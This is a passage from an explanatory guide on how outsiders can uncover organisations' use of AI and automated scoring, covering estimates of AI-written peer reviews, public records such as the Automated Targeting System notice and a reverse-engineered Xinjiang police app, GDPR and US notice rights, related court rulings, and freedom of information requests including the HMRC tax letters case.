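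The researchers found *P* by counting how often each adjective appeared in reviews from before ChatGPT. They found *Q* by having a language model review papers under the conference's instructions and counting its adjectives. Some differences were large. The word "meticulous" became about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence in the 2024 reviews for ICLR, one of the conferences.

They then looked for the value of α that best explained the new reviews. For any candidate value, they could calculate how probable each sentence *x* was under the mixture. They chose the α that made the whole collection most probable, which means maximising

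*L*(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)*P*(*x*) + α*Q*(*x*)],

where the sum runs over all the sentences.

Suppose, as an invented example, that "commendable" appears in 1% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences. If it appears in 1.9% of the new sentences, then α, the share written by AI, must be 10%, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. The real method combines the evidence from all the adjectives.

The researchers tested the method by mixing human and AI reviews in known proportions, and its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share of AI reviews. They then applied it to real reviews from four conferences.

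| Conference | Estimated α before ChatGPT | Estimated α after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% (2023) | 10.6% (2024) |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% (2022) | 9.1% (2023) |
| CoRL | 2.4% (2022) | 6.5% (2023) |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% (2023) |

The true share before ChatGPT was presumably close to zero, so the middle column roughly shows the method's error. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant increase. Correcting grammar with ChatGPT barely changed the estimates, but the method did count text as AI-generated when ChatGPT had expanded a reviewer's notes into full paragraphs.

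The estimate can't show how much of any one document AI wrote. An α of 10% could mean that AI wrote all of one review in ten, or a tenth of every review. A telltale word doesn't prove that AI wrote a sentence, either. In the invented example, only about 53% of the sentences containing "commendable" would come from AI.

Later estimates mostly come from running a detector on each document and counting the results. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis that classed over 21% of about 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. AI use had very likely grown since 2024, but the 21% can't be compared directly with the 10.6% figure, which counts sentences rather than reviews. NeurIPS found that 273 of 969 position papers submitted in 2026, or 28%, received Pangram's maximum AI score. The detector divides a paper into passages and gives the maximum score if it finds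 AI text in every passage, even if AI didn't write every word.

Counts like these can be corrected for the detector's mistakes. If it catches a share *d* of AI texts and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, then

α = (share flagged − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

The previous section's illustrative detector, with *d* at 90% and *f* at 2%, flagged 64 of an office's 1,000 letters. The formula gives (6.4% − 2%) / 88% = 5%, the correct share, even though 30% of the flags were false. The correction works only if *d* and *f* are accurate for that kind of letter.

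The mixture model would be difficult to apply to official letters. An outsider would need many letters from before and after the office might have started using AI, which a large law firm or advice charity might have but a single claimant would not. *P* could also change. If the office rewrote its standard paragraphs in the meantime, the model could count the new wording as AI writing. People may also pick up words common in AI writing by reading it, as Rao and colleagues warn. Human writing from before ChatGPT would then be a poorer guide to how people write now.

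## Traces in public documents, contracts and software

Documents written for another purpose can reveal a system that nobody suspected, whereas odd letters and outside tests help only once somebody suspects a particular office or company. Agencies publish tenders to buy software and job advertisements to staff it, suppliers publicize their customers, and companies tell investors where future profits will come from. An outsider can read all this without asking anyone, and then use a system's name in a records request.

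### What different documents reveal

Governments publish some lists of algorithms to inform the public. The documents in this table have other purposes, which affect what their authors include.

| Source | What it typically reveals | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| Official gazettes and government privacy notices | That a system exists, its legal purpose, whose data it holds | Scoring rules, error rates |
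| Company privacy policies | Kinds of data collected, broad purposes | Which decisions use the data |
| Budgets and annual reports | Cost, responsible department, expected savings | Product name, how the system works |
| Tenders and contracts | Buyer, supplier, price, required functions | Whether the finished system does what the buyer asked |
| Vendors' case studies | Names of customers, claimed benefits | Failures, which features each customer uses |
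| Patents | A method in detail, possible inputs | Whether anyone uses the method |
| Job advertisements | Software names, the team's tasks, early plans | Whether the project went ahead |
| Investor calls | Scale, timetable, expected revenue | Effects on individual customers |
| Code of apps and websites | Screens, data fields, menu options, some rules | What happens on the organisation's servers |

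Patents are weak evidence of use, since companies patent many ideas they never build. A job advertisement can be stronger evidence, depending on its wording. An agency that wants someone to "maintain" a claims-scoring model probably has one, while an agency that wants someone to "explore" scoring may not. One line in a public document can be enough to start an inquiry. Annual reports from Britain's benefits department, for example, prompted freedom of information requests.

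Vendors' advertising can show where else a troubled system may be in use. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers looked at promotional material from FAST Enterprises, one of the main companies behind Michigan's MiDAS. The company listed six other states that used its unemployment software, but it was unclear whether all six used automated fraud detection.

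Contracts are more precise, though they describe what a supplier promised. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American nonprofit, asked agencies for records about Fraudcaster, a fraud-detection product from Pondera Solutions. Many never replied. Some released contracts that required Pondera to deliver tests of the system's validity. According to Feathers, when EPIC asked for the test results, agencies stonewalled or objected that the results were proprietary or confidential. EPIC learned from the contracts that the tests should exist, but it did not find out how often the software was wrong.

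### The Automated Targeting System

The Automated Targeting System, the US government's system for scoring travellers, became widely known through a legal notice. The Privacy Act requires federal agencies to publish a description of every "system of records", which is any group of files they search by a person's name or identifying number. The Department of Homeland Security published the description of this system on 2 November 2006 in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette.

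DHS's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2006) explains that the system produced risk assessments of travellers, cargo and vehicles, using rules written by US Customs and Border Protection. To assess travellers, it used airline booking records, which could include payment details, seat numbers, one-way tickets, the number of bags and missed flights. The agency could keep each assessment, with a record of the rules behind it, for up to 40 years, and it kept even low-risk assessments in case something such as a link to terrorism emerged later. Travellers generally could not find out whether the system held a record about them, nor could they see or correct one.

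DHS did not publish the rules, any error rates or the date when it began scoring travellers, although the system itself goes back to the late 1990s. It said that the notice for a larger law enforcement database, the Treasury Enforcement Communications System, had previously covered the targeting system, and that a separate notice would give it "greater visibility". On this account, DHS had met its legal duty before 2006. Yet the digital rights group EFF wrote in *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* that the new notice had "revealed the existence" of the system. An agency can apparently satisfy a publication rule without even specialists learning what it is doing.

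Some early readers also seem to have thought that an existing system was only planned. ACLU's *Automated Targeting System* lists the Washington Post's headline from the next day, "US Plans to Screen All Who Enter, Leave Country". The notice encouraged this reading by referring to a "new system of records" that would take effect on 4 December. The notice became a political issue four weeks after it was published. On 30 November the Associated Press ran a story headlined "Feds Rate Travelers for Terrorism", and EPIC's *Automated Targeting System* lists a statement the following day by Senator Patrick Leahy, reacting to a report that the government was giving travellers terror scores.

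EFF had moved faster, making its first freedom of information request on 7 November, five days after the notice, according to a reply from DHS (2007). The requests covered privacy assessments of the system and of any predecessor that did the same job under a different name. That wording was sensible because a request for one name can miss all the records filed under an older one. DHS was still sending records in batches at the end of June 2007.

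### A police app in Xinjiang

An app contains part of the system itself, whereas a gazette notice contains only what officials chose to write. Someone with a copy of the app can reverse engineer it, as Human Rights Watch did with one used by police and other officials in Xinjiang, a region of western China where the government was detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims on a vast scale. The app connected officials to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which collects data about residents and flags people for them to investigate.

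Human Rights Watch had first studied the platform through government procurement documents. These showed that the platform drew on security cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones and computers, and that it sent some checkpoints warnings about people to stop. The documents did not show what kinds of people and behaviour officials were looking for, but the app later supplied much of this information.

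Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (May 2019) describes how the organisation obtained a copy of the app in early 2018. Late that year, it hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer the app, which means working out its design from the finished program. The investigators rebuilt some of the app's screens and menus from its code. Where they could not rebuild a page, they read the code to see what officials were asked to enter. A man who knew the app recognised it from the screenshots. The investigators had no username or password, so they never logged in, and they did not connect to the platform's servers.

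The code listed 36 "person types" for special attention and 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. The platform sent officials to investigate people who:

- used an "unusual" amount of electricity
- stayed abroad "too long"
- had a phone that had gone "off-grid"
- bought petrol for a car registered to someone else
- were related to someone with a new phone number.

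The code contained three possible instructions for people the system picked out at checkpoints: collect information, hold them for interrogation or arrest them immediately. Much of the behaviour that triggered suspicion was legal.

These findings helped explain what former residents had described. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week after his release from a detention centre. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and police told him to stay away from public places. They said they updated their list every day. Alim had learned that he was on a list, but not which rule had put him there.

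The app could not have shown that either. The investigators had no data about real individuals and could not see the central system, so they did not know how many people it flagged. Much of the system seemed to use simple rules, such as sending an officer whenever a car's driver was not its registered owner. It was unclear whether it also used more complex methods.

Code can also be misleading. The app contained code from Face++, a Chinese company, for logging in by facial recognition, but Human Rights Watch established separately that this code did not work. Anyone who had only searched the app for company names would have wrongly concluded that the code was in use. The investigators also had only one version of the app, from November 2017, and the authorities could have changed the criteria before the findings were published 18 months later. Other organisations can keep their rules from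 being found this way by storing them on a server and sending only the results to the phone.

### Delta's remarks to investors

Private companies rarely have to publish tenders, but they have good reason to tell investors about technology that might increase profits. On Delta Air Lines' quarterly results call on 10 July 2025, an analyst asked about its use of Fetcherr, an Israeli company whose AI recommends fares. The analyst recalled Delta saying earlier that this covered about 1% of its network. *Earnings call transcript* (2025) records that Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, replied that the figure was now about 3% of the domestic network, with a goal of about 20% by the end of the year.

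Eleven days later, three Democratic senators wrote to Delta. Their letter, published by Senator Warner's office (2025), drew on remarks to investors, press reports and claims on Fetcherr's website. It quoted Fetcherr's chief executive saying the technology was trained on "all the data we can get our hands on". The senators warned that fares could rise to each passenger's personal "pain point". Their evidence showed that Delta was using AI to raise revenue, but not that it was using personal data to set individual fares. They asked what data the system used, how many passengers it affected each day, and whether the 20% referred to fares, routes or something else.

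Delta (2025) replied on 31 July that it had never used, was not testing and did not plan to use any fare product that set individual prices from personal data. It said that the software used aggregated data, such as purchases on a particular route, and that human analysts oversaw its recommendations. It also said that it shared no personal information with Fetcherr and that customers could compare fares without signing in.

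This confirmed the trial and denied the most serious suspicion, but Delta did not give passenger numbers or explain the 20%. In November, 24 members of the House complained in a letter from Representative García's office (2025) that Delta had answered none of the senators' substantive questions, which was a little harsh because Delta had described the kind of data it used. They also asked questions that were harder to evade, including whether Delta accepted Fetcherr's recommendations by default, whether any of this was automatic, and whether Delta set individual prices using data that it did not class as "personal".

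They also quoted an earlier remark by Hauenstein that the technology would tailor fares "to you, the individual". That remark is hard to reconcile with Delta's denial, but executives promoting a new technology to investors may exaggerate what it can do. An outsider can't tell from the two statements which is more accurate.

In October 2026, fifteen months after the call, the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies to explain whether and how they use personal data to set prices or pay. Wenk (2026), in *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing*, confirms that Delta was among them. Novak (2026), in *Delta Air Lines Sued Over Alleged AI Surveillance Pricing*, describes a lawsuit by eight passengers who allege that Delta breaks a promise in its privacy policy to offer "the lowest applicable published fare". Delta responded that it has "zero tolerance"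 for discriminatory or predatory pricing.

### Systems that leave little trace

A search of public documents can easily miss a system. Suppose Daniel's benefits department bought its fraud model under the name "Customer Insight Platform, Phase 2". Searching tenders for "algorithm", "fraud" or "risk score" might find nothing. Searching for companies known to sell fraud software would work better, but only if the department bought from one of them.

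Framework contracts make the search harder. Under such a contract, a public body agrees terms with one or more suppliers for a broad category, such as data services, and agencies then place orders as needed. The original notice might cover dozens of possible tools and predate Daniel's model by several years. The order for the model might appear only as a payment to a large consultancy, with no indication of what the department bought.

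Subcontracting can hide who built a system. In Xinjiang, procurement notices named one company as the platform's supplier, while another had developed the app. Both belonged to the same state-owned military contractor, which made the connection easier to find. When the subcontractor is an unrelated firm, neither it nor the main supplier normally has to publish their contract.

An office may have no purchasing record for AI features added to software it already owns. A department might have bought a case-management program in 2019 and received an update in 2026 that summarises files or suggests which claims to check. If the existing licence covers the update, there is no new tender and perhaps no new budget line. The supplier's release notes may describe the feature, but they can't show whether the department switched it on. Staff who use a chatbot informally leave even less for outsiders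 to find. A lack of public records is therefore weak evidence that an office does not use AI, and it's getting weaker as suppliers build AI into ordinary office software.

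## Notices and requests about one's own case

A contract can show that an office bought a scoring system, but not whether the system scored a particular person. Some laws require organisations to notify people about automated decisions, or to answer when somebody asks. A person needs very little prior knowledge to make an access request, a legal demand for the data an organisation holds about them. Daniel, the claimant in the earlier example, would only have to know which department refused him. He would not need to know the model's name, or even suspect that it existed.

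### Rights under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, contains both kinds of right. Four of its articles matter here:

- Article 13 covers data that an organisation collects from the person directly. The organisation must tell them if it makes solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.
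- Article 14 requires the same when the data came from somewhere else, such as a credit agency.
- Article 15 lets people ask whether an organisation holds data about them, get a copy, and receive the same information about automated decisions. The organisation normally has a month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex.
- Article 22 bans solely automated decisions with such effects unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

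Companies often meet Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR with a paragraph in a privacy policy. Readers learn that the company may automate some decisions, but not whether it automated a decision about them.

Article 15 is more useful because the answer has to be about the requester. The right to a copy of one's data applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so it can reveal a score in a file. The GDPR guarantees an explanation of the logic only for the automated decisions that Article 22 covers. An organisation can also leave the score out of its reply, and the requester could not easily tell.

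### When a score counts as a decision

Many automated decisions involve two organisations, one that calculates a score and another that acts on it. A German case showed how both could avoid explaining themselves. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said its clients made the actual decisions.

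On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. A credit agency in this position owes people an explanation, and it may score them only if one of Article 22's exceptions applies. On SCHUFA's view, nobody would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender did not know how the score worked.

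The ruling depends on how much the lender relies on the score, and an applicant cannot see how much that is. A bank that rejects nearly everyone below a threshold clearly draws strongly on the score, but a bank whose staff approve a third of those applicants might not, and only the bank has the figures. Daniel's case would be harder still, because his score sent him to a review team, where a caseworker refused the claim over a missing document.

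The ruling came more than five years after OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the German court still had to apply it to her case.

### What an explanation has to contain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

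In October 2019, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The agency sent nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had already done its duty. CK went back to court. The court appointed an expert, who recommended giving her the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency had told the truth.

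In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. An organisation cannot refuse to explain a system because it is too complicated.

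The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a phone company requires a score of 50 and an applicant scores 44. The credit agency could tell her that she would have scored 53 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If she has lived there for four years, she now knows that the agency's record is wrong. But other changes might also have raised her score, and the agency chooses which to mention.

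Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that an organisation making this argument must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the expert's list of scores. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

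The ruling is an improvement because someone independent now checks the claim of secrecy. It also means that a person who doubts an explanation may have to complain or sue, which can take years. CK was still trying to enforce her 2019 judgment when the ruling came in February 2025.

### The gap in British law

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that Article 22C of the UK GDPR has applied since 5 February 2026. It gives people a right to information about any significant, solely automated decision about them that relies on personal data. They can also make representations, have a human intervene and contest the decision.

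None of these safeguards applies if a person was meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the result. The organisation is the first to decide whether someone was. When an employer gets this wrong, as the ICO thinks many have, rejected applicants hear nothing about the software and so have no reason to challenge it. British courts can take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

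A British claimant in Daniel's position would still have the ordinary right to a copy of his data, but the copy might not include the score. The Data Protection Act 2018 exempts risk classifications that government departments and local authorities use to detect unlawful claims for public money, to the extent that disclosure would stop the system from working effectively.

Huq proposes another way to challenge decisions that an official signs on a machine's recommendation. Under a 1970s case about grammar schools in Tameside, public authorities must take reasonable steps to get the information they need for a decision. Huq argues that officials who rely substantially on an AI system should therefore look into whether it is suitable and reliable. The argument is sensible, but such a challenge is hard to win, because courts step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries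 sufficient.

### American credit notices and the Eightfold suit

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, but two older laws require notices about credit. One, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses someone to give the specific main reasons, such as card balances that are too high for the applicant's credit limits. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. A specific reason can help an applicant find a mistake, but the lender could give the same reason whether a person or a machine made the decision.

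The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 applies when a decision relies on a "consumer report" from an outside agency. The lender must name the agency, which the applicant may never have heard of, and the applicant can then ask to see the file and dispute errors.

The FCRA also covers reports used in hiring, where the duties are stricter. Before obtaining a report, an employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get their permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, it must give them a copy. If it then rejects them, it must give them another notice, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains.

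Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, want courts to apply these duties to AI scores. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that they sued Eightfold on 20 January 2026. Eightfold sells software that helps large employers rank applicants. According to the complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, the software rates each applicant's match with a job from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5. The plaintiffs say these scores are part of consumer reports, and that nobody gave them the required notices or a chance to correct mistakes.

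When Kistler applied for two jobs at PayPal in December 2025, her only clue that Eightfold was involved was the application form's web address, which included "eightfold.ai/careers". Anyone can check the address for a supplier's name, but it does not show that the employer scored the application or considered the score.

National Law Review points out that the plaintiffs do not have to prove the software was biased. In this respect the case is simpler than Derek Mobley's discrimination suit against Workday. They do have to show that the FCRA covers Eightfold, which may depend on where its data comes from. The complaint quotes Eightfold's marketing and privacy policy, which describe collecting professional data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub. It offers less evidence that Eightfold gathered outside data about Kistler herself, alleging this only "upon information and belief".

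Eightfold denies the allegations. It argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). This argument is reasonable if the software only analyses what applicants and employers supply, but Eightfold looks more like a background-check company if it adds information about applicants from elsewhere.

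In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance that favoured the plaintiffs' reading. Under that guidance, the FCRA could cover a company that collected people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw. The withdrawal did not change the statute, as Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) notes, so the question is still open for the courts.

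The case has since moved from a California state court to federal court, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing over dismissal in July.

### Notice duties in newer laws

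The EU, Colorado and California have all written new notice duties, with different triggers and starting dates.

| Law | When people must be told | What they can learn | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A listed high-risk system makes a decision about them or helps to make it | That the organisation uses the system; on request, its role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 in the original act; the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest |
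| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Software materially influences an important decision, such as one about a job, loan or home | That the organisation uses the software; after a bad outcome, the part it played | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
| California's privacy regulations | Software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in a significant decision | That the business uses the software; on request, its logic and the outcome | 1 January 2027 for systems already in use |

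The AI Act goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR because it also covers systems that only assist a decision. The act also provides for an EU database of high-risk systems. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying parts of the act as part of its Digital Omnibus package.

Colorado replaced an earlier AI law before that law took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026 and that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), software "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The duty to give notice therefore still applies when a person signs off on the decision, whereas in Britain that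 sign-off can remove it.

Before a decision, an organisation need only post a general notice on a website. After a bad outcome, it has 30 days to describe the software's role and explain how the person can ask for the software's name, version, developer and data sources. The name alone could be very useful to an outsider. The organisation may withhold trade secrets but must tell the person if it does.

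The law has broad exceptions. It does not cover fraud prevention, so a model like Daniel's would probably fall outside it. It also excludes tools used only to summarise, translate or draft material for human review. A general-purpose chatbot is exempt if it was neither intended nor set up for important decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. So if an employee ignores those terms and asks the chatbot whom to reject, the people rejected might get no notice.

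Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's law, so people who should have received a notice cannot sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

California's test is closer to Britain's. The duty does not apply if a person who understands the software's output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Holland & Hart's *California’s AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* describes the state's additional rules on discrimination by AI hiring tools.

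### What ride-hailing drivers obtained

In 2020, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court in Amsterdam, using the GDPR's access rights to seek their data and an explanation of the decisions made about them. They suspected that software was allocating work, setting fares and flagging drivers for fraud. Some had lost their Uber accounts after being accused of fraud. A British drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange supported the drivers.

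The district court rejected much of their case in March 2021. It accepted Uber's argument that staff had been involved in closing the accounts, but ordered Ola to explain how it automatically made deductions from drivers' earnings.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely for the drivers. It found that Uber had not shown that its staff's role in several account closures was much more than symbolic, so these closures counted as automated decisions. The court ordered Uber to explain those decisions and how it used drivers' data to set fares. It ordered Ola to explain its fraud probability scores and the earnings profiles it used to allocate work. Both companies cited trade secrecy, but the court did not accept that as a reason to withhold everything. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court held it liable for €584,000 in penalties.

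The drivers succeeded because a court looked at what the reviewers had done. Uber would have told a driver who asked that a person made the decision. Getting a different answer took almost three years and an organised group. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* recommends that such companies keep a public register of the algorithms they use to manage workers, including how much each input matters. This would give drivers much of this information without a lawsuit.

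### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced a notice law for automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers that posted neither may not be breaking the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the tool's output must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor or override a conclusion based on other factors. Each employer judges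 whether its own tool meets this test.

An employer that posts no notice may therefore use no such tool, use one that it believes the law does not cover, or be breaking the law. The students could not tell which. If 370 of the 391 employers had no covered tool, the 13 notices would mean that 62% of the remaining 21 had posted one. If only 200 had no covered tool, the figure would be 7%. Employers can also send the notice by mail or email, so a search of websites could miss some.

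The New York State Comptroller's auditors had the same difficulty when they reviewed the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city department responsible had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17, but could only call them potential violations.

The department had received two complaints about hiring tools in the law's first two years. It relied on complaints to find violations, but candidates who never get a notice rarely know they have anything to complain about. Those who did complain might not have reached the right department, since three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline did not.

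## Freedom of information requests

An FOI request can get documents about the system itself, such as contracts, test results and staff instructions, while an access request gets people their own file. The person making an FOI request does not have to be someone the system has scored.

### Making a request

A British request can go through seven stages. Suppose Daniel, the claimant in the earlier example, wants to know whether his benefits department scores claims.

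1. He finds a lead, such as a line in the department's annual report about "analytical tools" for checking claims.
2. He words the request. If he asks "Do you use AI?", officials may say no because they call the model "analytics". He would do better to ask for the data protection impact assessment of any software that scores or ranks new claims. The law requires organisations to write such an assessment before many new uses of personal data, so he can ask for it without knowing the model's name.
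3. Officials search their records. They have 20 working days to tell him whether they hold the information and to send it or refuse. If the search would cost too much, they can refuse and suggest a narrower request.
4. Officials decide whether an exemption lets them withhold some or all of what they found.
5. If Daniel is dissatisfied, he asks for an internal review, in which someone else in the department reconsiders the reply.
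6. He can then complain to the ICO, which oversees FOI as well as data protection.
7. Daniel or the department can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which looks at the facts and the law afresh.

The law sets no time limit for an internal review. In its *Decision notice* (2024) on a request about tax letters, the ICO said it expects most reviews to take no more than 20 working days and complicated ones no more than 40. A requester then has 28 days from the ICO's decision to appeal to the tribunal. American federal agencies have 20 working days to answer a request, and a requester who has heard nothing by then can go straight to court.

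Some documents are much easier to get than others. In the Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports rated them by how easy they were to get, after two years of asking European authorities about welfare fraud systems.

| Document | Difficulty | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker handbooks | Easy | How much staff know about the system |
| Impact assessments | Easy | Which risks the agency recognised, and what it did about them |
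| List of inputs | Medium | Whether the system uses traits such as age, or stand-ins for them |
| Performance evaluations | Medium | How well the system works, and by what standard |
| Source code | Hard | The developers' design choices |
| Trained model | Hard | Which groups get higher scores, and whom the system misjudges |
| Training data | Very hard | Whether the past cases represent the people now being scored |

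The reporters usually began by asking an agency's press office whether the agency used machine learning to predict fraud and what the system was called. If the agency seemed unhelpful, they split their request, asking for technical documents before code. A broad request gives reluctant officials a procedural reason to stall, and the first few documents help reporters make the next request more precise.

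### Exemptions

Agencies that use fraud models rely most on the exemption for law enforcement. In Britain this is section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which also protects tax collection. An authority has to show that disclosure could cause real harm to one of the interests listed in the section. It also has to show that the harm is more likely than not or, on the lower standard, that there is a "very significant and weighty chance" of it.

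An authority that passes that test must still weigh the public interest in secrecy against the public interest in disclosure before it can refuse a request. If the two are equal, it has to release the information. A department could therefore withhold the score that triggers an investigation and still release the model's error rate.

Separate exemptions cover national security and commercial interests, including a supplier's trade secrets.

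The law allows an authority to neither confirm nor deny that it holds information when even admitting that a record exists could do damage. This works only if the authority gives the same answer whether or not it holds the information. If a tax office said "we have nothing" whenever it lacked a detection tool and refused to comment whenever it had one, fraudsters would soon learn that a refusal meant the tool existed.

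A reply that neither confirms nor denies that records exist is much worse for an outsider than an ordinary refusal, because the requester learns nothing from it. When a department refuses to release its model's test results, it at least confirms that the results exist.

### The tax letters

Thomas Elsbury runs a business that specialises in research and development tax relief, which cuts the tax bills of companies that do research or pays them a credit. Claimants and their advisers showed him letters from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, with American spellings and em dashes. Some were convincingly written but did not fit the facts of the claim. Small businesses had no named official to ask about this, because the unit handling their claims wrote from a central email address.

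The spellings and dashes were weak evidence, and a careless official could have made the factual errors. On 14 December 2023 Elsbury asked HMRC how its R&D compliance team used large language models "such as ChatGPT". He also asked about the choice of models, the security of claimants' data, the effect on accuracy, the rules for staff and any future plans. The First-tier Tribunal's *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025) records what followed.

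| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 January 2024 | HMRC replies that it holds the information but will not release it, because this could harm tax collection |
| 9 February 2024 | Elsbury asks for an internal review |
| 2 April 2024 | Still without an answer, he complains to the ICO |
| 24 May 2024 | HMRC upholds its refusal |
| 3 September 2024 | HMRC tells the ICO that it should have refused to confirm or deny holding the information |
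| 11 November 2024 | The ICO sides with HMRC |
| 4 December 2024 | Elsbury appeals |
| 27 June 2025 | The tribunal hears the case; Elsbury represents himself and the ICO does not attend |
| 2 August 2025 | The tribunal rules for Elsbury |

HMRC's first reply did not prove that it used AI, because Elsbury had asked for policies and plans as well as current uses. Even a memo telling staff not to use ChatGPT would have counted as information held. The ICO did not try to find out whether HMRC held any relevant information.

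The ICO defended secrecy by arguing that either answer would help fraudsters. If HMRC confirmed that it held the information, fraudsters might look for ways to avoid detection, and if it denied this, they might conclude that they had nothing to avoid. The ICO called the ambiguity "a powerful deterrent" because it made fraudsters less sure of success. Elsbury's request covered both picking out suspicious claims and writing letters. The argument is good for the first use but less convincing for the second, since a fraudster gains little from knowing that an official drafts replies with a chatbot.

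The First-tier Tribunal rejected the argument, partly because HMRC had offered no evidence for its assertion that answering would lead to more fraud. HMRC had also confirmed twice that it held the information, and the judges compared its change of position to forcing a genie back into its bottle.

The tribunal also thought that secrecy was harmful. Elsbury told it that claims had fallen from between 80,000 and 90,000 a year to 66,000, and that some small firms were repaying tax relief of £5,000 to £10,000 rather than deal with HMRC's letters. The tribunal found it plausible that distrust had put off honest claimants as much as enforcement had deterred fraudsters. HMRC's silence also strengthened the suspicion that some officials were using AI without permission.

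Nobody came to challenge Elsbury's evidence, so the findings about distrust are less secure than if the hearing had been contested. The tribunal gave some of its reasons in a confidential annex, and its rulings do not bind other tribunals. An agency could well win a similar case if it refuses from the start to confirm or deny that it holds the information and brings evidence of harm.

The tribunal accepted that the letters "indicated" AI use, but it did not find that HMRC had used AI, and it referred to HMRC's "use (or not)" of AI. It ordered HMRC to state whether it held the information in each part of the request, and then to release any it held or give legal grounds for refusing. Some professional advisers misread the decision. Shirley (2025) wrote in *AI in HMRC* that the tribunal had revealed that HMRC was using AI to assess and reject claims.

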